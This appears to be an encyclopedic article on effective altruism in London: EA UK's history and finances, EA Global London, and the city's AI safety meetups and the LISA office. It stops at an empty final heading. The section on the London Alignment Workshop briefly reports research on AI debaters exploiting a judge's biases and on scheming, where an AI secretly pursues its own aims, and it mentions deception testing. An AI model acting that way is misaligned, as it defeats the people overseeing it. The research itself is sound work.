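# Effective altruism in London and the city's AI safety community

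## What is EA London, and how did AI risk become one of its concerns?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. It grew out of charity-research and giving groups that started in Britain and the United States in the late 2000s. The usual problems its members work on, which they call cause areas, are global health, animal welfare, biosecurity and AI safety. AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI.

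Members choose among problems by asking how large each one is, how few people already work on it and how far extra effort would help. Those who favour working on AI risk apply these tests and argue that AI systems that outperform people at most tasks might pursue goals nobody intended, or give a few people overwhelming power. The damage could be permanent, and could include human extinction. Many members give future generations the same moral weight as people alive now, so they consider a permanent loss especially serious. They also argue that far fewer people work on preventing such outcomes than on building the systems. Sceptics, including some within the movement, answer that the probabilities are guesses, while a charity that hands out malaria nets can measure what it achieves.

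Community building is the paid or voluntary work of bringing people into EA and connecting them with each other, with ideas and with jobs. One small charity has specialised in this work in London. It was called EA London until 2022 and has been called Effective Altruism UK (EA UK) since then.

### From socials to a paid organiser

Sam Hilton started the group as a volunteer, though accounts differ on when. *Effective Altruism UK (formerly EA London)*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, gives March 2012. EA London's *Lessons from a full-time community builder. Part 1 of 4. Impact assessment*, published in autumn 2017, dates the first social event to April 2013. *Effective Altruism London* (2017), a funding plan that Hilton signed that October with Holly Morgan and David Nash, also places the launch four years earlier. The sources for 2013 were written closer to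 the event, but Hilton may have set up the group a year before its first official social. For its first few years, the group held only monthly socials and an occasional talk.

In June 2016 London members began paying Hilton to run the group full time for a year, on a budget of just over £30,000. Hilton also turned the group into a charity, which the Charity Commission's *EFFECTIVE ALTRUISM UK* entry shows as registered on 7 December 2016. The 2017 plan already describes EA London as a trading name of Effective Altruism UK.

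Hilton spent most of the year attracting people to the group. Events and publicity each took 22% of the time, and subgroups such as student societies took 16%. One-to-one support, Facebook groups and interns together took 1%. The group ran 70 events, and average monthly attendance rose from about 90 in summer 2016 to about 145 the following spring.

### What the first paid year achieved

EA London based its impact assessment on a three-step model in which people hear of the group, come to events, and then change what they do. It counted contacts and attendees for the first two steps. For the third, it surveyed people about changes they had made, asked follow-up questions, and counted only the changes it believed they could give evidence for.

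About 900 people came to EA London's events that year, 240 of them more than once. The group credited its events with 18 large changes in behaviour, 12 of which were Giving What We Can pledges to give away a tenth of one's income. It also counted 174 smaller changes to people's behaviour or beliefs.

EA London then estimated what difference the salary had made. Based on the events volunteers had run in earlier years, it estimated that an unpaid group would have achieved a third as much, so it attributed 12 large changes, eight of them pledges, to the funding. Before the year began, the organisers had predicted 30 to 85 large changes and 20 to 55 pledges.

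The shortfall arose because the organisers had based their forecasts on what people said about themselves in surveys. Some attendees had rated the group's effect on them as drastic, eight out of eight, but then could not point to clear evidence of any change. Anyone who wants to credit a community with people's later careers faces the same difficulty.

EA London estimated that it spent about $2,000 for each pledge or change of similar size, compared with perhaps $1,000 at other organisations that build the movement. The $1,000 figure came from conversations with people at those organisations. The $2,000 excludes volunteers' time and the roughly £15,000 that Hilton gave up by accepting a low wage, which would raise the cost by about three-quarters. One reader replied that half the cost-effectiveness of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the movement's central support body, would still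 be pretty good, and that the better question was what else the staff could have been doing.

The count could also be too low, because it excluded pledges at student groups (the organisers knew of three) and career plans that people had not yet acted on. The one-third estimate for volunteers is a judgement made without a comparison group. The numbers are so small that a few misjudged cases would change the result, and the organisers called their conclusions "rather weak". They declined to recommend for or against paying organisers in other cities.

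They found stories more persuasive. One attendee used contacts from EA London events to help set up an all-party parliamentary group on future generations. The group also founded the High Impact Policy Engine, a network for civil servants who want their careers to do more good. In the October 2017 plan, the three organisers concluded that introducing people to one another had done much to cause career changes and new projects.

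### Connections instead of attendance

Hilton went back to the civil service at the end of 2017, and Nash and Morgan took over part time. Their plan for 2018 asked donors for £32,945 and still set a target for turnout. Nash would work three days a week to maximise repeat attendance at events for people already committed to EA, and Morgan would work four days a week supporting the most promising careers and projects. The plan also listed reasons not to donate. Effective Altruism London conceded that local groups rarely had enough evidence of impact to justify much investment, and that volunteers working a few hours a week might capture most of the value, two points that came up again in 2025.

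CEA began funding community building in London in January 2019. Until then, London supporters had provided all the funding, according to Effective Altruism UK's 2024–25 trustees' report. Nash went full time, and the group's strategy for that year (EA London, 2019) dropped attendance as a goal altogether. Nash's reason was that some socials in 2017 had drawn more than 70 people, many of them newcomers with little interest in altruism or effectiveness, which made it harder for long-standing members to have conversations they valued. The group also left Meetup.com. *EA London Community Building Lessons Learnt* (DavidNash, 2019) explained that people mostly join that site for hobbies and friends. Nash thought the members with most to offer were often too busy to attend anything, so a group that focused on turnout would miss them.

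Staff instead held one-to-one career conversations, put people in touch with mentors, kept a directory of members and sent a monthly newsletter of jobs, research and events. They also helped people who shared a profession or cause run their own small meetings. The theory was that better connections make people more likely to find a more useful job or a better place to donate.

One reader of the strategy thought its measures rewarded people for doing more standard EA things, and gave the example of London members in government, who could help each other into senior posts without affecting the measures. Another disliked the move away from teaching skills, arguing that ambitious people come to events to improve. Nash answered that specialists teach skills better and that the main benefit of a workshop is usually meeting people.

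It was hard to tell whether the new approach worked. In an undated theory of change, Effective Altruism UK planned to ask people for feedback three months and a year after a one-to-one, and to ask staff at EA organisations whether the group had contributed to hiring decisions. In their 2024–25 report, the trustees refer readers to a section on achievements for details of impact measurement, but there they record only that the charity provided coaching and organised events.

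The group changed its name in 2022 out of concern for people outside the main hubs. About 14% of the UK population lives in London, Oxford and Cambridge, then the only places with paid organisers, and people elsewhere might hesitate to ask a group named after London for help. Newsletters and one-to-ones work at a distance, and a national group could keep in touch with members who moved away. Lynn Tan became co-director that year. Londoners probably noticed little difference, and two years later the trustees still described the people they served as "primarily in London".

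By then one-to-ones had become the largest activity. In a rough retrospective estimate, the trustees put them at 30% of staff and volunteer time in 2024–25, with another 20% for community events and programmes and 10% for helping subgroups. Charity Commission figures show that the organisation remained small and that its budget rose and fell sharply.

| Year to 31 March | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
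| 2021 | £52,760 | £69,370 |
| 2022 | £114,370 | £131,400 |
| 2023 | £252,550 | £239,970 |
| 2024 | £140,980 | £138,780 |
| 2025 | £136,490 | £77,081 |

Spending fell by nearly half in the last of these years, while income barely changed. The trustees reported about £99,000 in cash for community building, enough for roughly 18 months of spending. Their target was two to six months. Much of the cash was CEA money meant for later periods.

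### When AI came in

AI hardly figures in the group's early record. Of the seven new subgroups that EA London supported in 2016–17, two were student societies and two concerned policy; the others were for finance workers, Quakers and people interested in animal welfare. The group measured its success mainly by people's pledges to donate money. The first hints of a change date from autumn 2017. At a retreat that year, nine of the 33 participants changed their minds about which cause mattered most, though EA London did not report which way they moved. The October plan listed support for a "new Far Future group in London" among the activities under consideration. The movement then used "far future" to describe work on humanity's long-term future, including AI risk. Yet Nash's 2019 strategy does not mention AI, though it includes finance, animal welfare, student and software groups among those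 it would help.

The organisations around the group changed faster. In *EA Landscape in the UK*, DavidNash and lynn (2022) recall that in 2015 London had only Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to commit money to charity, and some charities that the American evaluator GiveWell recommends. Their survey, last updated in August 2024, lists well over a dozen organisations, including the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours and several global health charities. For AI, they name the company Conjecture, near London Bridge, and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office in Shoreditch. Arcadia Impact, which supports London's student groups, also runs AI meetups.

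DavidNash and lynn estimate that 200 to 300 people in London work at EA-related organisations. That figure covers every cause, not just AI safety, and the survey includes organisations with only a loose tie to the movement. They add that most Londoners with an interest in EA work elsewhere, in companies, the civil service, universities, hospitals or ordinary charities.

This evidence suggests that AI became a visible part of the London scene sometime between 2019 and 2024. It is much harder to establish when and why members' own priorities changed. The annual EA survey collects views from people across the movement, but EA London's theory of change leaves open whether the group could learn anything about the UK from it. The group counted attendees and pledges in its early years but never published a count of members by cause.

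The group's priorities most likely came from the wider movement. The 2017 plan defined a high-impact career by the global movement's research, and gave 80,000 Hours' list of top causes as its example. A group that advises people on that basis would start discussing AI when the wider movement did, even if nobody in London decided that it should. This is an inference, but it fits later events. CEA's chief executive opened the 2024 London edition of EA Global, CEA's main conference series, with the talk *Three journeys for effective altruism*. According to the EA Forum's summary, the talk presented AI safety as likely to remain the most featured cause, with meaningful room for the others. Hiring probably mattered too, because a newsletter that listed vacancies would include those at AI safety organisations once they were recruiting in London. EA UK continued to cover other causes. In 2024–25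 it advertised jobs in global health and animal welfare, as well as in reducing global catastrophic risks, the category that would include AI.

### The argument over closing

EA UK advertised for a new director on 11 June 2025 (abrahamrowe, 2025, *EA UK is hiring a new Director!*). It described London as having the world's highest concentration of effective altruists, and itself as a one-person organisation with a little over nine months of secure funding.

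Nash then made the opposite pitch in *We should shut down EA UK, change our mind*. He wrote that closure was a likely outcome, despite the money in the bank, unless someone turned up with a compelling strategy. He thought EA in the UK had done well over the past decade, with many organisations and with sympathisers in government, technology and the media, though he did not claim counterfactual credit for that. He argued that this success had left a national or city group with fewer easy and useful things to do. A new director would have to find something that was missing and that no other body was likely to provide.

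This reasoning had developed over several years. In 2019 Nash had justified dropping publicity and outreach to wealthy donors partly by saying that other organisations did them better. In 2022 the new national group left student societies to CEA and others. A group that does only what nobody else will do can expect to have fewer tasks as the movement grows.

Several people took up his invitation to change his mind. One argued that first conversations with newcomers were especially valuable, above all for people who had not come through a university group. This person thought a gifted organiser who held a few hundred of these conversations, and also looked for useful connections and resources for EA groups in the UK, might justify a budget of 100,000 a year, but did not know how many EA UK held. Another asked how much it was worth to maintain past success, and how likely decline would be without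 a director. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* gives some support to this worry, as it records moderate falls in engagement with CEA's programmes through 2023 and 2024, before growth of 20–25% in 2025.

The most damaging reply for EA UK came from someone with experience at EA Germany, who suspected that some national groups continue out of habit. If one-to-ones happen by video call, a single European organisation could run them for several countries with one director and one database. This counts against the 2019 strategy's claim that a London group's advantage was meeting people face to face. But an adviser abroad might not know London's employers and subgroups well enough to make the introductions the whole approach depended on.

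A more practical reply was that donations covered about 30% of EA UK's costs without any fundraising, so the trustees could hire someone for as many hours as that money would cover. Failing that, they could leave the charity in a state that volunteers could pick up later. This was close to the volunteer-run model that the 2017 plan had raised as an argument against its own proposal. Neither side offered measured results from the years of one-to-ones, which would have done more to settle the debate than any of these arguments.

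### A director from AI safety

The board kept the charity open. On 12 February 2026 Jessica Wen, a trustee, announced Gergő Gáspár as director. *What does EA UK do?*, which Gáspár wrote that April under his forum name, gergo, dates his takeover to January. Gáspár studied psychology and built up a university EA group in Budapest that became the national group, EA Hungary. He founded AI Safety Hungary in 2022 and later spent two years as a part-time director of the European Network for AI Safety. He also co-founded Amplify, a marketing agency for organisations that recruit people into fields such as AI safety.

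The board of Effective Altruism UK asked him to strengthen the organisation and the network around it, and expected to make one or two hires. It did not present this as an AI appointment, but his career shows how close EA and AI safety community building had become. In January, *The Three Pillars* (gergo, 2026) had set out a single strategy for local and national groups in both fields, with recruiting new members as one of its basic functions.

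Nash had moved away from recruitment in 2019, but some of it returned under Gáspár. The 2026 *London Effective Altruism* newcomer meetup is for students and professionals who are not yet part of the London community, and its organisers ask people who have been to five or more events not to come. EA UK also worked with CEA on a national conference. Gáspár asked members in February where it should take place and advertised for paid organisers in March. The plan appears to have become *EAGxOxford 2026*, a conference for the UK and Ireland scheduled for 25 to 27 September.

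On 21 March, gergo (2026) announced in *The London EA Events Luma page is LIVE!* that a dormant events calendar had been revived. He wrote that London had plenty of events but the groups running them often knew little about each other, so the page would list everyone's events in one place. EA UK's listings that spring included a hackathon on AI and biology and a mixer for professionals thinking of moving into AI safety, both at LISA, and a screening of an AI documentary. Other organisations ran most of these events, so the calendar is better evidence of what was happening in London than of what EA UK chose to promote.

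## What happens at EA Global London, and how much of it concerns AI?

The biggest event in London's EA calendar is EA Global London, a three-day conference that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs every year. CEA's staff choose the content, judge the applications and handle the production. The EA Global series is designed for people who already understand the movement's main ideas and are acting on them. Local organisers run EAGx conferences and one-day EA Summits for newcomers, with CEA's support. EA Global draws people from all over the world, so attendance in London is a poor guide to the size of the London community.

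### A weekend of meetings

The conference has recently taken place at the InterContinental hotel beside the O2 arena. In 2025 it opened with a reception on Friday, followed by two full days of talks, workshops and meetups, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Global* page for that year. The suggested donation was £400, and people could ask for help with travel costs.

Many attendees spend more time in one-to-one meetings than in talks. They list what they do and what they can help with on an app called Swapcard, then request meetings with people who interest them. Robert Harling, who leads the EA Global programme, estimated in *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025) that more than 10,000 meetings took place over the 2025 weekend. If each involved two people, that is about 12 or 13 per attendee, close to the dozen or so that in-person attendees reported in 2021, when the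 in-person programme had only 22 sessions.

CEA puts many talks on YouTube, so someone who misses one can usually watch it later. A conversation with a possible employer, funder or collaborator is harder to replace, and attendees consistently name one-to-ones among the most valuable parts of the event. CEA was already experimenting with them at the first London conference, where five of its staff held 15-minute meetings with about a third of the attendees. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, November 2017* (2017) described these meetings as very valuable on a first look.

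More recently, CEA tested offering fewer talks by cutting a stage from its 2024 Boston conference. This saved about $55,000 on audiovisual services, and only a couple of people complained in the feedback survey. According to *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team*, CEA made a single main stage the default for American conferences in 2025 but allowed for more stages in London because it draws a bigger crowd.

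Frances Lorenz, who joined the EA Global team in 2023, flew in from Canada for the 2021 London conference. Lorenz knew nobody in person and was trying out AI safety community building. In *10 Years of EA Global*, Lorenz recalls that Sawyer Bernath, who then ran an organisation called BERI, noticed this and got in touch to offer advice.

### Attendance since 2017

EA Global began in August 2015 with conferences in California, Oxford and Melbourne. Labenz's *Review of EA Global 2016* reported just over 1,000 people at the 2016 conference in Berkeley. The first EA Global London ran from 3 to 5 November 2017 at Imperial College. CEA did not give its attendance, but described the 253 people who had answered the attendee survey by then as "almost half" of those who came, which implies a little over 500.

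| London edition | Attendance |
|---|---|
| 2017 | A little over 500 (estimate) |
| 2021 | About 900 in person, 630 online |
| 2022 | Between about 1,300 and 1,500 |
| 2023 | About 1,500 |
| 2024 | About 1,400 |
| 2025 | 1,596 |

London also hosted the conference in 2018 and 2019, and the pandemic moved EA Global online in 2020. Early attendance figures are rough. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA’s 2017 review and 2018 plans* (2017) gives more than 1,600 attendees for the three 2017 conferences combined, while *EA Global in 2022 and plans for 2023* gives about 1,200.

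CEA cut most travel grants for 2023 and forecast perhaps 1,000 people at each EA Global, but about 1,500 came to the one in London. The 2025 London conference was 12% larger than the one before, and Harling thinks it was probably the largest in-person gathering of effective altruists ever.

The next edition ran from 29 to 31 May 2026. Shortly before the application deadline, *David Solar's quick takes* reported that CEA already had more applications than the year before and that the event looked set to be the biggest yet. No final attendance figure appears to be public.

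### Who gets in

One member of CEA's staff reads each application, and one or two more look at borderline cases. They consider whether the applicant understands EA's main ideas, and whether the conference would help the applicant or the people they meet do useful work. They may turn down someone who mainly wants to meet like-minded people, or someone who writes only that they plan to start an AI safety organisation, with no details or relevant experience. CEA says it does not favour any cause in admissions and has no target for the number of attendees from each cause.

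CEA approves most applications to EA Global, and the share rose from about 68% in 2019 to 76% in 2022 and 2023 and 84% in 2024. CEA suspects the latest rise is partly because it began to require less knowledge of EA from people with substantial work experience. The number of applications fell from nearly 6,000 in 2022 to about 3,500 in 2024, and CEA worried that many suitable people were not applying because they thought the bar was higher than it is.

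A commenter on *How CEA approaches applications to our programs* who had applied to four programmes described long, personal application forms and unsigned form letters in reply. The commenter argued that because people treat EA as part of their identity, a rejection feels like a judgement of their values even when it is not one. In the post itself, CEA concedes that people who hold ordinary jobs and donate have been the movement's "lifeblood", but says that EA Global mostly serves people facing other kinds of decisions. CEA points those it turns away to EAGx conferences, local groups and online events.

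A harder question for CEA is why it screens applicants at all when it admits five in six. One reader suggested letting everyone in, since the worst case seemed to be a few extra people who were a poor fit. Another noted that most business conferences accept anyone who pays. CEA answered that its current applicants don't show much about who would apply to an open conference. It expected many more unsuitable applicants, and thought that senior people, whom newcomers most want to meet, would stop coming if chance conversations became less useful.

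The 2021 London conference gives some evidence on both sides. CEA doubled its in-person size at short notice, and one regular attendee complained afterwards that the average participant seemed less promising and good matches were harder to find, but acknowledged that this might be because they had become more senior themselves. In-person attendees gave the conference one of the best scores in the series. CEA still filtered applicants that year, so the conference doesn't show what would happen without a filter. Another reader proposed a shorter form for obvious cases, which would be a more modest experiment, but CEA said it lacked the staff to run a more complicated process.

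### What the surveys can show

EA Global London has become much cheaper to run. CEA spent $1.7 million on the venue and catering in 2023 and $800,000 in 2024, though only about 100 fewer people attended. In 2025 the net cost, after contributions from attendees, was around $850 a head, or roughly $1.36 million for the whole conference. The smaller EAGx conferences averaged about $580 a head in 2024, and attendees rated them slightly higher than EA Global that year. Organisers attribute most of the difference in cost to the small number of venues that can hold more than a thousand people, which often require events to use their own expensive caterers.

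The score is the average answer, from 0 to 10, when CEA asks how likely people are to recommend the event to a friend or colleague with similar interests. London 2025 got 9.07 from 523 replies, which *A reflection on EA Global London* calls the highest on record for an EA Global. The three conferences of 2022 averaged only slightly lower, at 9.02, and in-person attendees in London in 2021 gave 9.1. If answers varied as much in 2025 as they did in London in 2018, chance alone could move the average by about a tenth of a point.

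The two-thirds of attendees who did not reply matter more, because people who enjoyed the weekend are probably more likely to fill in a form. If everyone who did not reply would have given an 8, the true average would be about 8.4. The score is still good evidence that several hundred people left happy and that cheaper catering did not spoil the event for them, but it does not measure whether they went on to do more good.

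CEA also counts connections, meaning new acquaintances an attendee would feel comfortable asking for a favour. *10 Years of EA Global* reports more than 155,000 connections since 2018 from over 18,000 attendees, or eight to nine each. The 18,000 probably includes many people more than once, because just 2,294 people accounted for EA Global's 2,870 attendances in 2024.

The 155,000 is probably an extrapolation too. In 2021 CEA multiplied the average from its survey by the total number of attendees, and warned that the result was probably too high because keen networkers are more likely to reply. The 2022 figures seem to have been calculated the same way. *EA Global in 2022 and plans for 2023* attributes over 36,000 connections to about 1,200 respondents, which would be 30 each. Dividing those connections among everyone who attended gives eight or nine each, which is much more plausible.

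Even an exact count of connections would treat a brief, friendly chat the same as an introduction that leads to a grant. When a critic of the 2021 results made this point, CEA largely agreed, and it now counts "impactful connections" separately, though attendees still decide which ones qualify. It reported about 11,500 of these, out of some 27,000 connections, across the three 2024 conferences.

Attendees also rate EA Global as five or six times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. *Review of EA Global Bay Area 2024 (Global Catastrophic Risks)* describes the question, whose options range from less than a tenth of the alternative's value to more than ten times it. Attendees have to guess how valuable the alternative would have been, and they answer soon after an event they mostly enjoyed.

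CEA tries to find out what attendees did later. After the 2017 London conference, 28% of respondents expected to make major changes to their plans, mostly a new direction within the same field, and CEA began interviewing both people who had changed course and people who had not. It now sends a survey three or four months after each event, but only 5–10% of attendees answer. The published replies are anecdotes that CEA picked to illustrate its impact. After London 2024, for example, one attendee received about $35,000 for a farmed-animal charity from a donor met at the conference, and estimated a 5% chance of meeting that donor otherwise. Another, who had been 50% likely to apply before the conference, became co-director of a national EA group.

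Since then CEA has started using LinkedIn to count people who took part in its programmes and now hold jobs it considers high-impact. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at about 2,700 in 2025, up 20% in a year. Li, McCurdy and colleagues say the count does not show that the programmes led people to these jobs, and it covers all CEA's programmes, not just EA Global. A comparison group would help CEA judge the effect of attending EA Global. In 2024, 216 people cancelled their tickets because they could not afford to go. CEA could compare their later careers with those of similar people who went, although the two groups would differ in how much money they had and perhaps in where they lived.

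Without such a study, people rely on rough estimates. In *EAG London 2026*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argued that a 5% chance of an impactful career would justify spending $1,000 on an attendee, and credited a current job to a contact made around the 2025 conference. At that rate, each impactful career would cost $20,000, which many funders might accept, but the 5% is hypothetical. One reader agreed that people should attend but disputed the premise that EA now has plenty of money, arguing that work on extreme poverty alone could absorb far more than the movement has.

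### AI on the programme

The available accounts lack the detail needed to estimate AI's share of the programme reliably, or to compare 2017 with 2025 and 2026 by number of sessions. Harling mentions "dozens" of talks, workshops and other activities in 2025 but doesn't divide them by cause, and CEA's November 2017 update describes that year's programme only by theme. However, the titles and speakers that CEA and attendees have mentioned show how AI's prominence changed.

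AI was not among the topics advertised for the first London conference. The 2017 *EA Global* page of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) listed basic income, moral trade (bargains between people with different values), government and policy, and individual versus collective action. Some speakers did work on catastrophic risks, among them two from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), whose subjects include AI. CSER's *Effective Altruism Global London* (2017) reports that Shahar Avin gave a talk, Haydn Belfield led a workshop, and they encouraged dozens of students and early-career researchers to work on existential risk. CEA already thought that work on the long-term future was probably the best way to help others, and was planning a small retreat on AI strategy for January 2018.

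By 2024 AI featured prominently in the chief executive's opening talk. Will MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the movement, and the researcher Fin Moorhouse closed the 2025 conference with a session on EA's broader importance and its relationship to AI safety. More than 400 people came, about a quarter of all attendees, and some stood because the seats ran out. MacAskill would probably fill a room on most subjects, but CEA chose this one to close its largest conference.

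The same programme also covered other causes, with a panel on insect farming and its effects on animal welfare, and talks by the philosopher Toby Ord and the development economist Rachel Glennerster. Arvo Muñoz Morán presented early results from the Digital Consciousness Model, which concerns whether AI systems might be conscious, so the number of AI sessions depends on whether topics other than safety are counted. Earlier London conferences included a panel on farmed fish and shrimp (2022) and a talk by the former minister Rory Stewart on making aid agencies more effective (2024).

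The stories that CEA collected after London 2024 show a similar mix. Two of the five concern AI. In one, an organiser recruited a teammate for an event on AI governance, and in the other, someone at a think tank got advice from AI companies and safety organisations on a response to the EU's AI Act. The others concern animal welfare, a national EA group and pledges to donate. All three stories from that year's Bay Area conference were about AI, but CEA had devoted that conference to global catastrophic risks. It dropped that focus in 2025, partly because most attendees said they would have come without it.

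Attendees who spend the weekend in one-to-ones largely choose how much of it concerns AI. In 2026 MIT FutureTech (2026), a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sent eight people to London, who met staff from AISI, the AI research organisation Epoch and several other organisations. The group reported that people in AI economics, safety and governance were very interested in its work. *Reflect & Connect*, a separate morning session for attendees who work in AI safety, filled up and had a waiting list. Bentham's Bulldog, who was at the same conference, wrote mostly about animals and philosophy, and met people developing cultivated meat. AI came up there too. Lewis Bollard, a prominent advocate for farmed animals, thought there was a real chance that factory farming would survive the arrival of human-level AI.

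## Where do people working on AI safety in London meet?

Most of London's AI safety gatherings are small, and many take place in one of two buildings less than a mile apart. Newspeak House in Bethnal Green is an independent college and events space for people interested in politics and technology. LISA, the shared office at 25 Holywell Row in Shoreditch, also hosts talks and socials.

### Socials and evening talks

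The Paperclip Club was a social at Newspeak House for people doing technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its name refers to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into them. Edward Saperia, who runs Newspeak House, hosted it with Luke Thorburn and Francis Rhys Ward. In their undated invitation, *Paperclip Club (AI Safety Meetup)*, the hosts described the London scene as small but growing, and thought most researchers had had little chance to meet people from other labs. Guests could propose discussions on the night, but the main aim was to make friends.

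AI Safety London's first session, also undated and held at Newspeak House, was more structured. Kabir Kumar, founder of AI-Plans, explained how to test whether a model is aligned. Andrew Martin, who runs a security company, then argued that AI safety research often fails to persuade the people who could act on it. He thought cybersecurity practitioners could turn that research into working safeguards because their field already has regulations, standards and audits. The organisers planned to stream the talks, and people who missed them could still come for drinks.

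Women in AI Safety first met at LISA on 7 August 2024, when Rebecca Gorman, chief executive of Aligned AI, gave a talk before a social. The group met there again on 27 February, probably in 2025, for dinner, an hour with Julia Bossmann and networking. Bossmann co-founded More Light, which paid for the dinner and aims to protect whistleblowers at leading AI companies.

LISA also runs events. Sixty-one people came to *Dine & Align*, a dinner for 30 visiting fellows from two Cambridge programmes. LISA's calendar shows that more than 120 people signed up for a conversation with Will MacAskill around the time of EA Global in May 2026. It also lists a research talk and two hackathons with BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. *How can I make AI go well?*, a spring mixer for people considering a career change, gave priority to professionals who did not yet work in the field. After a few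 brief talks, the organisers matched guests for short conversations.

Other events require more commitment. *Saturday AI Safety Studio* began at LISA on 9 May 2026. Its organisers took 15 people per cohort and screened shortlisted applicants in a 15-minute call. They wanted people who would use it to work on their next career step, and told applicants not to expect lectures or casual drinks.

### Reading groups

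The Kings AI Reading Group, at King's College London, covers AI safety and governance, and more general topics such as reinforcement learning and the robustness of neural networks. Members meet on Microsoft Teams. A presenter might review a published paper, summarise a policy proposal or try out an idea for an experiment, and the others give feedback. Presenters can ask the organisers to keep a talk off the website, which probably makes it easier to show unfinished work. In its latest announcement, in August 2025, the group said it was taking a summer break.

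Students on Newspeak House's 2025–26 course in political technology set up a study group at the college to examine AI safety as a social movement, with its own beliefs, institutions and sources of power. Only they and the faculty could attend. The invitation to one session, *Origins and metaphors of 'AI Safety'*, describes how the group worked.

Before the session, the organisers recommended three books that argue advanced AI could be catastrophic: Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They also recommended LessWrong, a discussion site where many of these ideas developed. The previous session had considered AI safety as a technical field that should give equal weight to short-term risks and accidents. This time the group borrowed anthropology's idea of a "charter myth", a founding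 story that justifies a society's customs and institutions.

The organisers asked participants how terms such as "superintelligence" and "existential risk" mark people as insiders or outsiders, what feelings they evoke, and how they are used to justify funding or claims to authority. Four people attended. The group deliberately set aside whether the risks are real, so its method can't show that the worries are mistaken. A concept can unite a community and attract money to it and still be correct. But the questions are reasonable for a field in which a few funders and a shared vocabulary affect who gets a desk or a grant.

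### Research meetings

The largest research meeting in this record is the London Alignment Workshop, which the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI held on 2 and 3 March 2026. More than 200 researchers, policymakers and people from industry attended. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) lists three opening and keynote talks, 12 main talks and 19 lightning talks. Of the 34 speakers, eight worked at Google DeepMind and four at AISI, the government's AI Security Institute, which are two of London's biggest employers in the field.

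Adam Gleave of FAR.AI opened by arguing that companies and governments cannot hold each other to account without a shared definition of a safe system. Gleave proposed an engineering standard that outsiders could audit. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told theorists that their work would be more useful if it made testable predictions and took account of computing costs.

Two of the talks reached different conclusions about debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing cases before a judge so that a weaker supervisor can assess difficult work. Konstantinos Voudouris of AISI found that debate can backfire when the debaters exploit the judge's biases. Rory Greig of Google DeepMind showed that it can make a judge harder to manipulate during training. Both can be true, since the effect depends on the judge's weaknesses and on what the debaters learn to exploit. Christopher Summerfield, of Oxford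 and AISI, criticised research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. He compared this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, and argued that the methods used to study scheming risk circularity.

FAR.AI scheduled the next workshop for Seoul in July, so London was one stop in an international series. In London, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) experimented with networking events and shared desks in a new office in 2025. A conference for 100 invited guests on governance and employees' voice inside leading AI companies was due to take place at the Palace of Westminster on 20 November 2026. Institutes at Oxford and Harvard convened it and Baroness Beeban Kidron was the host, according to Democratic Intelligence's *AI* (2026). All the places were taken in advance.

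### What a shared office adds

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office, opened in September 2023. Its founders set out the case for it in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* (Fox, Brozowski and colleagues). People at a meetup have a couple of hours together and may not see each other again for a month, while people who share an office can ask for help the same afternoon. A researcher might need help installing software, or ten minutes with someone who will try to find the flaw in a new idea. Some conversations are too sensitive for an ordinary coworking space. People who want to start an organisation can also get to know a possible co-founder over months of shared lunches.

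LISA also provides meals and meeting rooms and helps with visas and accommodation. Its founders planned to offer fiscal sponsorship too, which lets a new project receive grants through an existing organisation before setting up its own. Short-term visitors could use the office for free. Long-term residents paid different rates depending on their circumstances, and LISA encouraged people who could not pay to get in touch.

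The evidence that this works comes mostly from LISA and its members. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, Henry Sleight of MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, wrote that the programme's MATS 4.1 round "would not have been possible without LISA". Many of its participants found collaborators in the office, and one took a job with a member organisation. Sleight was well placed to know, but also sat on LISA's advisory board. A fairer test would compare researchers who got desks at LISA with those who applied and did not.

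An office can also narrow the range of people someone meets. LISA's founders chose residents partly for "cultural fit" and agreement with its mission, and they acknowledged the risk of groupthink. They responded by supporting many different research programmes and expecting some to fail. They also argued that AISI did not make LISA redundant, because AISI focused on evaluating the most advanced models while LISA could house more fundamental research.

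### LISA's residents, money and size

The first residents included BlueDot Impact, the research company Leap Labs, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo and BlueDot were still there in early 2025, when LISA advertised for a chief executive. The office also hosted six training, research and start-up programmes, and individual researchers with ties to more than 50 other organisations and universities. LISA had five full-time staff. It had become a charity on 14 January that year, and the Charity Commission lists it under its legal name, *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*.

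LISA's largest known funder is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to EA that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a grant of £1,268,000 in March 2025. Its earlier grants to LISA were a first one of $237,000, £563,600 for general support, and £640,000 over two years for the shared office. The four grants total about $3.4 million. LISA advertised for a chief executive with experience of raising money from Open Philanthropy and several similar funders, including Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy, so it expected to keep relying on this small group of donors.

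LISA plans to move to a much larger home in King's Cross during 2027. In December 2026 it announced that it had agreed to rent six floors of a new building there, with 82,000 square feet of space. La Vie Zine's *AI Safety Nonprofit Takes 82K SF At BlackRock's King's Cross Campus* (2026) reports that OpenAI took 89,000 square feet nearby earlier in 2026. Krzysztof Bar, LISA's chief executive, said it had already outgrown Shoreditch and wanted room for organisations "that do not exist yet". Nobody yet knows whether London has enough AI safety organisations to fill the space. The announcement gives no headcount, but at 100 square feet a person, a common rule of thumb for offices, the six floors would hold about 800 people, or fewer if LISA set aside much of the space for events.

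### LEAH and Arcadia Impact

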